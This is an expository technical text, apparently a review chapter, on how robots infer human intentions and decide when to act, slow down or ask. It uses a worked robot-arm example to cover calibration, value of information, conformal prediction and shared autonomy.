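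Researchers often also report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen crossing above a randomly chosen non-crossing. Dividing every probability by five doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change the AUC. *MTF-Net* (2026), which presents a predictor of pedestrians' intentions, nevertheless uses the AUC to evaluate the predictor's confidence, and counts any probability above 0.5 as a prediction of crossing. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, report an AUC of 0.94 on one collection of driving videos and 0.79 on a larger, more varied one. They chose their cut-off mainly to maximise the F1 score, which depends on the numbers of missed crossings and false alarms but not on their costs.

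### Measuring calibration near the thresholds

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. People should cross in 10% of the reaches to which it gives a 10% probability of crossing. An evaluator can only check this on groups of reaches, because a single reach either ends in a crossing or doesn't. According to *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), calibration is hard to learn for road users' paths partly because recordings usually show only one future for each scene.

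The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

An error in the predicted probability matters to the arm mainly when the prediction and the observed frequency lie on opposite sides of a threshold. The bins should therefore have edges at 0.036 and 0.294 and be narrow near them. A single bin from 0 to 0.1 would mix reaches where the arm proceeds with reaches where it slows down.

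Checking the lower threshold takes a fair amount of data. If nobody crosses in 50 reaches that the predictor rated below 3.6%, the true crossing frequency could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a frequency above the threshold takes 82 such reaches without a crossing. Large errors show up sooner, since a true frequency of 10% would produce about five crossings in 50 reaches.

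### What miscalibration costs

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive the cost of miscalibration for a choice between two actions. It is zero if the prediction leads to the same action as the observed frequency c would. Otherwise, in the notation of the threshold formula, it is

(N + M) × |c − p*|.

For proceeding and slowing down, N + M is 83 and p* is 3/83. If the predicted probability is 0.02 and the true frequency is 0.10, the arm proceeds when it should slow down, and the excess cost is 5.3 seconds. A prediction of 0.05 at a true frequency of 0.25 has a larger error but no excess cost, because the arm should slow down at either value.

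They also prove that recalibrating the predictor and keeping the same threshold gives the best decisions possible from the predictor's output alone. Recalibrating means replacing each prediction with the frequency observed for it. Moving the threshold instead works equally well if the observed frequency never falls as the prediction rises. With the predictor that divides probabilities by five, the arm could start slowing down at a stated probability of 0.7% instead of 3.6%.

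A calibrated predictor isn't necessarily useful. One that doesn't use the camera and always gives 25% is perfectly calibrated on this bench, but it makes the arm slow down every time, at an expected cost of 7.25 seconds instead of 6.2. Recalibration can't recover the difference, because the predictor gives the same number to reaches with different true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this the grouping loss. They study a partial remedy, multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be right within subgroups too, such as new and experienced workers.

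A low calibration error can also be misleading. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) points out that actions change abruptly at a threshold, but some popular calibration measures let the errors of neighbouring predictions cancel. Suppose the predictor gives 29% for reaches where people cross 39% of the time, and 30% for equally many where they cross 19% of the time. Pooled, these predictions look almost perfect, with an average of 29.5% and an observed frequency of 29%. But the arm slows down in the first group, where it should stop, and stops in the second, where it should slow down. It loses an average of 1.7 seconds per reach.

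*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a measure that avoids this problem by calculating the payoff a decision-maker loses by trusting the predictor. An evaluator can calculate it for one fixed decision, which suits a bench with a settled cost table. If many robots will use the predictor, the evaluator can instead calculate the worst case among all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a measure that limits the harm to any decision-maker and that evaluators can estimate accurately from a small sample.

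### How well calibrated intention predictors are

The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) finds that calibration has received far less attention than other aspects of uncertainty in motion prediction. According to the survey, current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new or interactive ones, where a robot most needs to be careful.

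Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) measured the calibration of a model that predicts drivers' intentions in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering approach*. The model gives probabilities for keeping the lane, moving left and moving right, and updates them with every frame of drone recordings of highway traffic. Its expected calibration error for lane changes was 0.056. They then applied isotonic regression, using separate recordings to fit a non-decreasing step function from predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. The error fell to 0.022, and accuracy rose slightly from 94.4% to 95.0%.

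Before this correction, the average error was small, but drivers changed lanes much more often than predicted when the predictor gave a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. On the bench, the threshold for stopping is in that range.

*Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Pedestrian Detection* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a system that detects pedestrians by sound. Its standard calibration error was only about 0.07, although its "pedestrian" detections were right 18% of the time. The system was overconfident when it reported a pedestrian and underconfident when it reported none. These errors cancelled because the measure binned both kinds of result together by confidence. An evaluator should instead bin by the probability of the dangerous event.

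Calibration can also change over time. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds that path predictors' errors fall into a low group and a high group, and that a predictor moves between the two during a drive. The share of high errors ranged from 5.9% to 42.3% across models and datasets.

The probabilities can also be wrong because crossings are more common in the training set than in reality. A predictor trained on equal numbers of crossings and non-crossings would give crossing probabilities of 25%, 75% and 50% after the bench's three motions. The arm would then stop after the third motion when it should slow down, but this adds only 0.15 seconds to the average cost, whereas understating the risk fivefold adds 3.7 seconds. The designer can correct the imbalance by multiplying the predictor's odds of a crossing by the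 real prior odds, 1 to 3, which restores the correct probabilities of 10%, 50% and 25%.

Some designers aim for calibration during training. *DD-MDN* (2026) trains a predictor of people's paths with the logarithmic loss, which rewards predicting the true probabilities. The predicted probabilities can still be wrong in situations that the training recordings don't contain.

### Intentions missing from the list

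The bench's two categories, "clear" and "crosses", cover every movement. But suppose the likelihoods for "crosses" come only from recordings of people reaching for a tool rack, and a worker lunges after a falling screw. The camera records four motions, each with probability 0.03 under "clear" and 0.01 under "crosses". Both probabilities are low, but Bayes' rule uses only their ratio, 3:1, so the four motions raise the odds of "clear" from 3:1 to 243:1. The robot calculates a 99.6% probability that the hand will stay clear, and the arm proceeds.

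Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed intentions, so even when the true intention is missing from the list, one of the others can become nearly certain just by fitting the person's behavior less badly than the rest. For example, the software of the test car in the Tempe crash had no goal for crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

There are several ways to keep the robot from becoming too sure, and each has a price.

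#### Adding an "other" intention

A designer can add an intention called "other", under which every motion is equally likely. Suppose the camera distinguishes ten kinds of motion, so that each has probability 0.1 under "other", and the prior for "other" is 1%. During the lunge, the probability of "other" rises to 4%, 13%, 33% and then 62%. If the designer gives "other" the same costs as "crosses", the arm slows down after the first two motions and stops after the third. Without "other", the arm would proceed from the second motion on.

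But a harmless, unusual movement also makes "other" more probable, which can make the robot stop needlessly and lose eight seconds each time. Unfamiliar behaviour also isn't always harder to predict. Ashayer and colleagues measured how much each case differed from their training data, and found that leaving out the least familiar 20% of cases raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a similar idea in a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. If the person's movements don't match any listed goal, the robot selects none and leaves the person in full control. Meanwhile, a language model keeps proposing new goals. In a study, 11 of 12 people preferred this design to the three alternatives, including steering without help. Tasks took about as long as they did without help, but people spent less of that time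 steering. The study didn't test the "no goal" rule separately. The bench also has no operator to take over, so the arm there would have to stop if no goal matched.

Fu and colleagues also cap the probability of any goal at 95%. On the bench, this cap would keep the probability of a crossing at 5% or more. That is above the first threshold, so the arm would never proceed at full speed.

#### Mixing in a uniform distribution

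Yoon and Sankaranarayanan keep 70% of the posterior at each step and spread the other 30% equally over all the listed intentions, to catch changes of intention quickly. Suppose four motions in a row favour "clear" by 3 to 1, and the person then changes course, so that each further motion favours "crosses" by 3 to 1. With this mixing, the arm stops after one of the new motions instead of five.

But the probability of a crossing then never falls below about 8%, even when the person is staying clear, no matter how many motions favour "clear" by 3 to 1. The arm therefore slows down on every reach.

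Mixing also gives no probability to intentions that aren't on the list, and it protects less as the list grows. With 32 intentions, as in some of Yoon and Sankaranarayanan's tests, mixing guarantees each one a probability of only 0.9%. If just one of them is dangerous, that is too little to make the arm slow down. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan's predictions also became less accurate as they listed more intentions.

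#### Lowering the assumed rationality

When its predictions keep failing, the robot can conclude that the person follows its model less closely than it assumed. Hu and colleagues therefore call the rationality coefficient β, which their car estimates as it drives, "model confidence".

Suppose the arm considers β = 1 and β = 0 equally probable, and the worker makes four motions in a row that are quickest for neither intention. Each of these motions has probability 0.2 if β is 1 and one third if β is 0, because all three possible motions are then equally likely. After the four motions, the probability that β is 0 rises to 89%. A fifth motion that is quickest for "clear" then lowers the probability of a crossing from 25% to only 23%, whereas it would lower it to 10% if the arm were certain that β is 1.

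The drawback is that while β is low, the robot learns less from everyone's movements, including those of people who follow the model. It also doesn't learn what the person wants. A worker who efficiently pursues a goal that isn't on the robot's list seems erratic under the model, so the arm can only respond with general caution.

None of these methods can identify a lunge that starts exactly like a harmless reach.

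### Rules that rely less on the probabilities

A designer who distrusts the probabilities can choose a decision rule that depends on them less. Minimax ignores them and selects the action whose highest possible cost is lowest, so it always stops the arm.

Conditional value at risk is a compromise that averages the cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst fifth. At a 10% probability of crossing, half of the worst fifth are crossings and half are not:

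- Proceed: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50
- Slow down: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 3 = 11.5
- Stop: 8

This rule stops the arm where minimising expected cost would slow it down. On the bench, it is equivalent to multiplying the probability of a crossing by five, capping the result at 1, and then minimising expected cost. The thresholds therefore fall to about 0.7% and 5.9%, a fifth of their previous values.

The table shows the true average cost per reach, in seconds, when the predictor is correct and when it divides every crossing probability by five.

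| Rule | Correct predictor | Crossings understated fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | **6.2** | 9.9 |
| Lowest average over the worst fifth | 8 | **6.2** |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 8 | 8 |
| Act on the most probable intention | 12.4 | 25 |

Minimising expected cost is the best rule on average if the probabilities are right. The worst-fifth rule does best in the last column because its factor of five exactly cancels the predictor's error. If the predictor understated crossings tenfold, the worst-fifth rule would slow the arm down every time, at a cost of 7.25 seconds, compared with 13.45 seconds for minimising expected cost. But the worst-fifth rule can't help with an intention to which the predictor assigns zero probability.

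The worst-case rule doesn't use probabilities, so a bad predictor can't affect it. That is a strong argument for the rule when nobody has tested the probabilities and an error could kill someone. The rule still depends on the list of intentions and the cost table, because it compares actions only by their worst outcome among the listed intentions.

The main argument against both cautious rules is that needless caution wastes time and can be dangerous. With a correct predictor, each rule loses 1.8 seconds per reach compared with minimising expected cost, or half an hour over a thousand reaches. Ashayer and colleagues note that unnecessary hesitation by a self-driving car increases the risk of an accident, as unsafe actions do.

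In the cost table, a collision is already much worse than a delay, so a designer should have a further reason to add a cautious rule. One good reason is evidence that the predictor understates danger, though recalibrating the predictor would then be better than being cautious everywhere. Another is that the people at risk care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than the average cost reflects.

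A designer can also limit the caution to cases where the data leave doubt. Kılınç and colleagues tested Venn–ABERS, a calibration method that gives a range of probabilities instead of a single number. For their better model, the ranges were about 0.03 wide on average. The arm could then choose the action with the lowest worst-case expected cost across the range. If the range is 9–12%, it slows down, as it would for any single probability in that range. If the range is 28–31%, it stops, which has an expected cost at most 0.24 seconds higher than slowing down. The method's formal guarantee assumes independent samples, but successive video frames are not independent. Conformal prediction, a related approach, gives a set of possible intentions instead of a range of probabilities.

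Hu and colleagues use the worst case only as a last resort. They point out that any planner that relies on probabilities can fail when a person does something improbable. Their car has a "shield", which overrides the planner with an emergency manoeuvre if some physically possible human action could otherwise take the car out of its safe states. The shield doesn't depend on the list of intentions, but frequent emergency manoeuvres are slow and uncomfortable. In simulations with recorded human driving, a planner that anticipated these overrides performed at least 16% better on average than one that didn't. An arm with such a shield could move at full speed while the hand was far away, and would have to stop only when the hand came close enough to reach the arm's path.

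### Tests for an evaluator

An evaluator can check whether a planner uses the whole posterior by changing the probabilities while keeping the most probable intention the same. The earlier crossing probabilities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.45 work well because each requires a different action. Pairs of values on either side of a threshold, such as 0.03 and 0.04, show whether the planner switches actions at the right point. The evaluator can also split "clear" into several harmless intentions and check that the action stays the same, as it should.

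These checks don't show whether the probabilities are right, so the evaluator should measure cost as well as accuracy. Nobody knows the true probability of a crossing on a single reach, but recordings show what the person did. The evaluator can use them to average the cost of the arm's chosen actions, then repeat the calculation with a recalibrated predictor. For the predictor that divides by five, recalibration would lower the average cost from 9.9 to 6.2 seconds and leave accuracy at 75%, so the excess cost due to miscalibration is 3.7 seconds.

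Calculating these averages separately for new workers and unfamiliar tasks is useful because the probabilities are most likely to be wrong there. The method assumes that people would have moved the same way whatever the arm did. If a worker pulled back because the arm sped up, the recording can't show what would have happened if the arm had slowed down, so the evaluator needs live trials at safe speeds. A robot helping someone has a similar problem, because it can mistake the effects of its own assistance for evidence of what the person wants.

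To test how the robot handles an intention missing from its list, the evaluator can remove one intention and its training data, then replay recordings of people who had that intention. The evaluator should record how confident the robot becomes in a wrong intention, how long the arm takes to slow down or stop, and how much more cost it incurs than with the full list. The evaluator should also replay ordinary reaches and count the needless stops, because an arm that always stops would never hit anyone in this test.

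## When to ask before acting

If the arm is unsure what the worker will do, it can ask before committing to a movement. Suppose the delay and the interruption together are as bad as losing 2 seconds of work. The arm can then treat asking as another possible action, which is worth choosing if the answer saves more than 2 seconds on average.

### The value of a perfect answer

If the worker always answers correctly, the arm proceeds at a cost of 0 when the worker will stay clear and stops at a cost of 8 when the worker will cross. Before the worker answers, the expected cost is therefore 8p, where p is the probability of a crossing. The value of the answer is the expected cost of the best action without it, minus 8p.

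| Probability of crossing | Lowest expected cost without asking | Expected cost with the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.45 | 8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

At a price of 2, the arm should ask on the second and third of these reaches but not on the first.

The general definition covers any question with possible answers y:

VoI = min EC(a | x) − Σ P(y | x) min EC(a | x, y),

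where each minimum is over the actions a. *Value of Information* (2026) gives the same definition with utilities in place of costs. Its agent calculates this value for each question it could ask, subtracts the price, and asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive. If the robot's probabilities are right, the value before the price is never negative, because the robot can always ignore the answer.

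On the bench, the value of a perfect answer depends on what the arm would do without it:

- If p is below 0.036, the arm would proceed. The answer saves 92 seconds if the person crosses, so it is worth 92p.
- If p is between 0.036 and 0.294, the arm would slow down. The answer saves 3 seconds if the person stays clear and 12 if the person crosses, so it is worth 3(1 − p) + 12p = 3 + 9p.
- If p is above 0.294, the arm would stop. The answer saves 8 seconds if the person stays clear and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 8(1 − p).

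The first expression exceeds 2 when p is above about 0.022, and the last exceeds 2 when p is below 0.75. Asking is therefore worthwhile when p is between those two values.

The value of an answer peaks at p = 5/17, where it is 5.65 seconds, so the arm should never ask a question that takes longer than that. Entropy peaks at p = 0.5, where an answer is worth only 4 seconds. The peaks differ because the arm already stops at any probability above 5/17. Above that point, an answer helps only if it reveals that stopping is unnecessary, which becomes less likely as p rises.

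*Act or Clarify?* (2026) notes that the value of a perfect answer equals the expected regret of the best action available without it, which is how much worse that action turns out, on average, than the one a fully informed agent would choose. The paper proposes that expected regret also explains when people ask each other for clarification, since uncertainty matters most to them when mistakes have serious consequences.

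### Imperfect answers

Workers can mishear a question or change their minds. Suppose the answer is correct 90% of the time, whatever the person intends, and that p is 0.10. The arm hears "crossing" with probability 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.18. Half of those answers are false alarms, so the probability of a crossing rises to 0.5 and the arm stops. It hears "clear" with probability 0.82. The probability of a crossing then falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012, and the arm proceeds at an expected cost of 1.22. The overall expected cost is

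0.18 × 8 + 0.82 × 1.22 = 2.44.

Without the worker's answer, the expected loss is 4.7 seconds. The answer reduces it by 2.26 seconds, barely more than the time it takes to ask. If the worker were right only 80% of the time, the answer would reduce it by only 0.62 seconds, so the arm shouldn't ask.

An answer that is right 70% of the time has no value here, because the arm slows down whether the answer moves the probability of a crossing to 0.21 or to 0.045. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points to permission as another reason an answer can be valuable. A robot that is sure a person wants a locked cabinet opened may still need to ask if it is allowed to open it.

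The same calculation shows how much a sensor is worth. The camera lowers the bench's average cost from 7.25 to 6.2 seconds, so it is worth 1.05 seconds per reach.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies this reasoning to a robot that has just failed at a task and diagnosed the fault. If the diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected cost is 11 − 10p for repairing the fault without help and 6 − 1.5p for asking a person first. The cost of asking also depends on p because the robot falls back on its own diagnosis when the answer doesn't help. At p = 0.4, the expected cost is 7.0 for repairing and 5.4 for asking, so the robot should ask. At p = 0.8, it is 3.0 for repairing and 4.8 for asking, so the robot should make the repair without asking.

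The two costs are equal at p = 0.59 if asking the question has a cost of 3. If asking has a cost of 1, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.82. At a cost of 6, it should ask only when p is below 0.24, and at 10 it should never ask. In these formulas p is the robot's accuracy, so a robot with poor diagnostic software should ask even about faults that better software could identify.

A robot that can ask anything has too many possible questions to evaluate them all. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore describes a method that generates a few candidate questions and actions, estimates the value of each, and asks only if the best question's value, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the best action's value.

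### Chow's reject rule

Under the 0-1 loss, the calculation reduces to a single comparison. Acting on the most probable intention has an expected cost of 1 − max P(i | x), and a perfect answer would lower that to zero. If abstaining or asking costs c, the robot should do so when

1 − max P(i | x) > c.

This is Chow's reject rule, after the engineer C. K. Chow. At c = 0.3, it gives the same 70% cut-off as the earlier example of a fixed-cost action. With two intentions, the robot never abstains if c is 0.5 or more, because the best guess is always at least 50% probable.

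Chow's rule, like the confidence score, ignores what the less probable intentions are. If "clear" has a probability of 0.6 and the far shelf has the other 0.4, a perfect answer is worth nothing, because the arm would proceed either way. If the other 0.4 is on a crossing, the answer is worth 8 − 0.4 × 8 = 4.8 seconds.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) replaces the single threshold with a full cost table for a robot that receives written instructions. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse it.

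| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2 because a person who insists might persuade the robot to carry it out. The confidence needed to execute depends on what else the instruction could be. If the instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot should execute it when "clear" is more than 5/6 probable. If it is either clear or unsafe, "clear" must be more than 18/19 probable. Raising the cost of an unsafe execution from 20 to 100 raises the second threshold to 98/99 but leaves the threshold for refusing unchanged, so the robot asks more often but does not refuse more often.

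Derner set up the system with household instructions and tested it with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. On new household instructions, the system's average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 when the model chose an action from a simple prompt, chose one from a prompt that stated the costs, or planned without a check. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In two unfamiliar robot settings, its cost was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and significantly higher in none.

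These results come from decisions about text, which no robot carried out. The three alternatives also had no labelled examples to learn from, and Derner saw test results before defining the range of designs to choose from.

One failure in the study shows how much the rule depends on finely graded probabilities. A simpler version asked the model ten times whether an instruction was clear and used each answer's share of the votes as its probability. The votes were often unanimous, and the robot's decision then depended on how much probability the system still assigned to the other answer. For two of the six model configurations this was too much, and the robot never executed a clear instruction.

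### Conformal prediction

Many robots decide when to ask by using conformal prediction, which turns a predictor's scores into a set of possible intentions. The designer chooses how often the set must contain the true intention, and the method uses the predictor's past errors to determine how large the set should be.

The designer first records N situations and the true intention in each. The score for a recording is 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the true intention, so a high score means a poor prediction. The designer then sorts the scores in increasing order. For a target of 85%, the cut-off is the score at position 0.85 × (N + 1), rounded up. In a new situation, the set contains every intention whose score would be at or below the cut-off. The robot acts on an intention if it is the only one in the set, and asks if there are several.

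Suppose the designer of the bench has 1,000 recorded reaches, in exactly the proportions the earlier probabilities imply. The 851st score is 0.5, so the set contains every intention with a probability of at least 0.5. After the first and third motions, the set contains only "clear", so the arm proceeds. After the second motion, both intentions have a probability of 0.5, so both are in the set and the arm asks.

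#### Asking only when the actions differ

KnowNo, a system from 2023, applied this method to robots that plan with a language model. The robot asks for help if the set contains more than one candidate plan. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) introduced a related method, Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), that starts from the person's intentions.

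RCIP keeps every intention whose probability is above a threshold and finds the best robot action for each. The robot asks only if those actions differ. For example, a robot helping to sort household objects may not know if the person thinks of a bin as "vegetables" or "produce". A carrot goes in that bin either way, so the robot doesn't ask. On the bench, this rule would avoid pointless questions about the far shelf.

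To set the threshold, RCIP tries many values on 400 recorded interactions, together with several settings for how sharply the predictor separates likely from unlikely intentions. A statistical test keeps only the combinations that meet the designer's limit on errors, with 99% confidence. The designer can also limit how often the robot asks. Sometimes no combination meets both limits, which means the predictor isn't good enough.

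In one simulation, a robot car and a human-driven car each had to cross a room through one of five hallways, which were wide enough for only one car. The simulated driver chose a hallway without announcing it.

| Method | Success rate | Help rate |
|---|---|---|
| RCIP | 86% | 27% |
| KnowNo | 87% | 58% |
| Never ask | 59% | 0% |

With a better predictor, RCIP's help rate fell to 4% while its success rate stayed at 87%. The reduction in help requests was smaller with real robot arms. In a sorting task where a general-purpose vision-language model predicted the person's intention, the robot asked for help in 87% of the tasks with RCIP and 98% with KnowNo, and the success rates were nearly equal. RCIP also adjusts the predictor's sharpness, which KnowNo leaves fixed, so these results don't show how much of the reduction comes from comparing actions.

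RCIP assumes that the person's intention is on a finite list, that the person can put it into words, and that the robot can carry out the action it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the last assumption. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and uses a vision-language model to pick the outcomes that fit the instruction, or "none of the above".

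If the conformal set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If the set has several members, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to guide the arm and learns from the correction. To reduce overconfidence, the model first lists what the person might want. For example, if it is told to put a block in the hole on the side of someone's dominant hand, it has to consider that the person may be left-handed.

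When instructions were ambiguous, asking raised the success rate by 15% over an earlier method that never asked, according to the paper's results, although its introduction gives 30%. People also had to intervene less. When the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, they intervened in 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in and 16% when the robot requested help because several copies of its control software disagreed. The comparison counts a whole question as one time step, which is reasonable only if questions take people very little time and effort.

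#### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

A guarantee of 85% means the set will contain the true intention in at least 85% of new situations, provided they resemble the recorded ones. The guarantee holds even if the predictor's probabilities are badly wrong, which is an advantage over calculating expected costs from those probabilities. A bad predictor only makes the sets larger, so the robot asks more questions.

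However, the guarantee is an average over all situations. On the bench, the sets contain the true intention in 90% of reaches overall but in only 75% of those that begin with the third motion. Derner also points out that the guarantee doesn't hold in a new setting, and that it applies to the labels in the set, not the costs of the resulting actions.

The bench example shows how much that last omission can matter. The table assumes that answers are always correct, that each one has a cost of 2, and that the arm acts on an intention whenever it is the only one in the set.

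| Target | Asks after | Set contains the truth | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Second motion | 90% | 11.8 |
| 92% | Second and third motions | 95% | 7.6 |
| 99% | Every motion | 100% | 4.0 |

The first two arms meet their targets, but they do worse than an arm that never asks and always takes the Bayes action, at 6.2 seconds. Every miss is a crossing that the arm meets at full speed, yet the guarantee gives it the same weight as a needless stop. The sets also don't depend on how long a question takes. If that time rose from 2 to 4.5 seconds, the arm should ask only after the third motion, when the answer is worth 5.25 seconds, but none of the three targets leads to that policy.

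Much of the cost comes from treating one intention as certain when acting. If the arm uses the 85% sets only to decide when to ask, and otherwise takes the Bayes action, its average cost falls to 5.6 seconds. RCIP's statistical test can also limit losses other than a missing action, as long as they lie between 0 and 1, so a designer could rescale the cost to that range and limit it directly.

### Actions that reveal intentions

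A robot can also learn what a person wants by acting and watching the response. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* looks for "critical decision points", situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. For example, once the ingredients for both a salad and a stew are on the counter, whether the person puts the kale in the bowl or the pan reveals which dish they are making.

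The robot looks up to four moves ahead, alternating its own moves with the person's likely replies. It scores each sequence on how useful the actions would be for many possible dishes and on how much the robot would learn about the goal. It then makes the first move of the best sequence, watches the person and plans again. The robot does the general work, such as fetching water, which leaves the person mostly with steps specific to one dish.

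In simulated cooking with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, this method added 0.70 unnecessary steps. A robot that inferred the person's goal but didn't act to reveal it added 11.0. A robot that mainly tried to gain as much information as possible added 7.02, because it often took informative actions that didn't help. In one trial, a real robot using this last approach fetched an onion when the person was making a smoothie.

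The simulated people followed a recipe without mistakes and never changed their minds, and neither they nor the robot could wait. The method also did well in two trials with a real robot, taking one extra step in one and three in the other, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives. But the partner in both was one of the researchers, and two trials with an informed partner are weak evidence of how the method would work with other people.

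Probing is riskier in traffic. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018) studies a robot car trying to move into a lane where a person is driving. If the car starts to move over, a cautious driver slows down and an aggressive one may speed up. If it waits, the driver keeps a steady speed and the car learns nothing about the driver.

Their car gets a bonus for actions that are likely to change its belief about the driver. Participants in a driving simulator reported feeling unsafe when the other car changed lanes very close to them, so the car multiplies the bonus by the probability that a careful human driver would take the same action. In preliminary simulations, the bonus made the car more efficient than a policy that didn't explore, and weighting the bonus this way made the car safer.

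A probe can also change the intention it is meant to measure. For example, a worker who had planned to cross might pull back if the arm edged forward.

### The burden on people

If the answers are always correct and each question adds a cost of 2 seconds, asking is worthwhile after all three of the bench's motions and cuts the average cost from 6.2 seconds to 4.0. But the arm would then ask a question on every reach, and the thousandth would probably annoy the worker more than the first. If the cost of a question settled at 4.5 seconds, the arm should ask on only a fifth of the reaches, and the average cost would be 6.05 seconds, hardly better than never asking.

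*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) includes this effect in the cost of interrupting, which jumps after each question and then falls steadily to a minimum. Suppose the cost on the bench jumped to 6 seconds after a question and fell back to 2 over the next minute. The arm should then wait about 11 seconds before asking again if the crossing probability is 0.25, and about 32 seconds if it is 0.10.

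A robot that compares the changing penalty for interrupting with its entropy over the person's goals may ask about a difference that doesn't affect its next action. It could avoid such questions by comparing that penalty with the value of information instead.

When researchers choose how to score robots, they also decide how heavily to penalise questions, often without stating it. *PACT* (2026) divides a robot's accuracy by 1 plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that asks at every step and is right 90% of the time scores 0.45, while one that never asks and is right half the time scores 0.5. An extra question improves the score only if it adds more correct steps than the current score, so a robot with a higher score has to gain more from each question. The measure also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it would favour the robot that never asks even if its mistakes injured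 people.

A robot that acts instead of asking still burdens people. *Robots Influencing Humans* presents its method partly as a way to spare people repeated questions, which are especially hard on those who are busy, in conversation or unable to speak easily. The paper measures extra steps, but not how people feel about being steered towards moves that reveal their intentions. People can decline to answer a question, but they may not notice that a robot has arranged the work so that their next move reveals what they intend.

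## Helping a person before their goal is clear

The arm on the bench makes one choice per reach, but a robot that helps someone steer a gripper towards an object chooses a new movement many times a second, and each movement changes where the next one starts. If the robot waits until it is sure which object the person wants, the person may have done most of the steering by then.

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control a task together. Most shared autonomy systems use a predict-then-act design, which settles on one goal and then helps with that goal alone. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that instead helps with all the plausible goals at once, and compares the two approaches in three studies with people.

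### From one choice to many steps

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of acting step by step when part of the state is hidden. In the version that Javdani and colleagues use, the robot knows where everything is, and only the person's goal, which stays the same throughout the task, is hidden. At each step, the person moves a joystick, and the robot updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule and then adds a movement of its own.

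The best movement has the lowest expected cost over the rest of the task, not just at the current step. Let V*(x, b) be the lowest expected total cost from position x with belief b. Then

V*(x, b) = min { Σ b(g) C(x, a, g) + E[V*(x′, b′)] },

where the minimum is over the robot's actions a, the sum is over the goals g, and C is the cost of the current step. The new position x′ and new belief b′ depend on what the person does next.

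The last term makes the problem hard. To calculate it, the robot has to consider everything the person might do, how each input would change its belief, and what it would do in response. With only three robot actions and three joystick inputs per step, a ten-step task has about 3.5 billion possible sequences. Real joysticks and arms move continuously, so the problem generally can't be solved exactly.

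### The hindsight approximation

Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called QMDP, or hindsight optimization. For each goal, the robot calculates Q(x, a, g), the total remaining cost of taking action a now and then acting optimally with the goal known to be g. It averages these costs over its belief,

Q(x, a, b) = Σ b(g) Q(x, a, g),

and takes the action with the lowest average. This is the expected-cost rule from the bench, with remaining costs as the entries in the table.

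The method is fast because its computation grows with the number of goals rather than the number of possible futures. Javdani and colleagues also chose a cost that depends only on the distance to the goal, and assumed for this calculation that the person would stop steering and let the robot finish. A simple formula then gives the remaining cost for each goal, and the robot can update its assistance 50 times a second.

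This approximation is fast, but it underestimates the true cost because it uses a separate best plan for each goal, while the robot has to start with one plan for both. Suppose a robot carrying a box is 10 seconds from each of two shelves, which lie in opposite directions. The person wants the left shelf with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. If the robot knew which shelf the person wanted, it would need 10 seconds, so the approximation gives a cost of 10. But if the robot finds out only when it reaches a shelf, it should go left first, and 40% of the time it will need another 20 seconds to cross to the other shelf. Its expected cost is then 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18 seconds.

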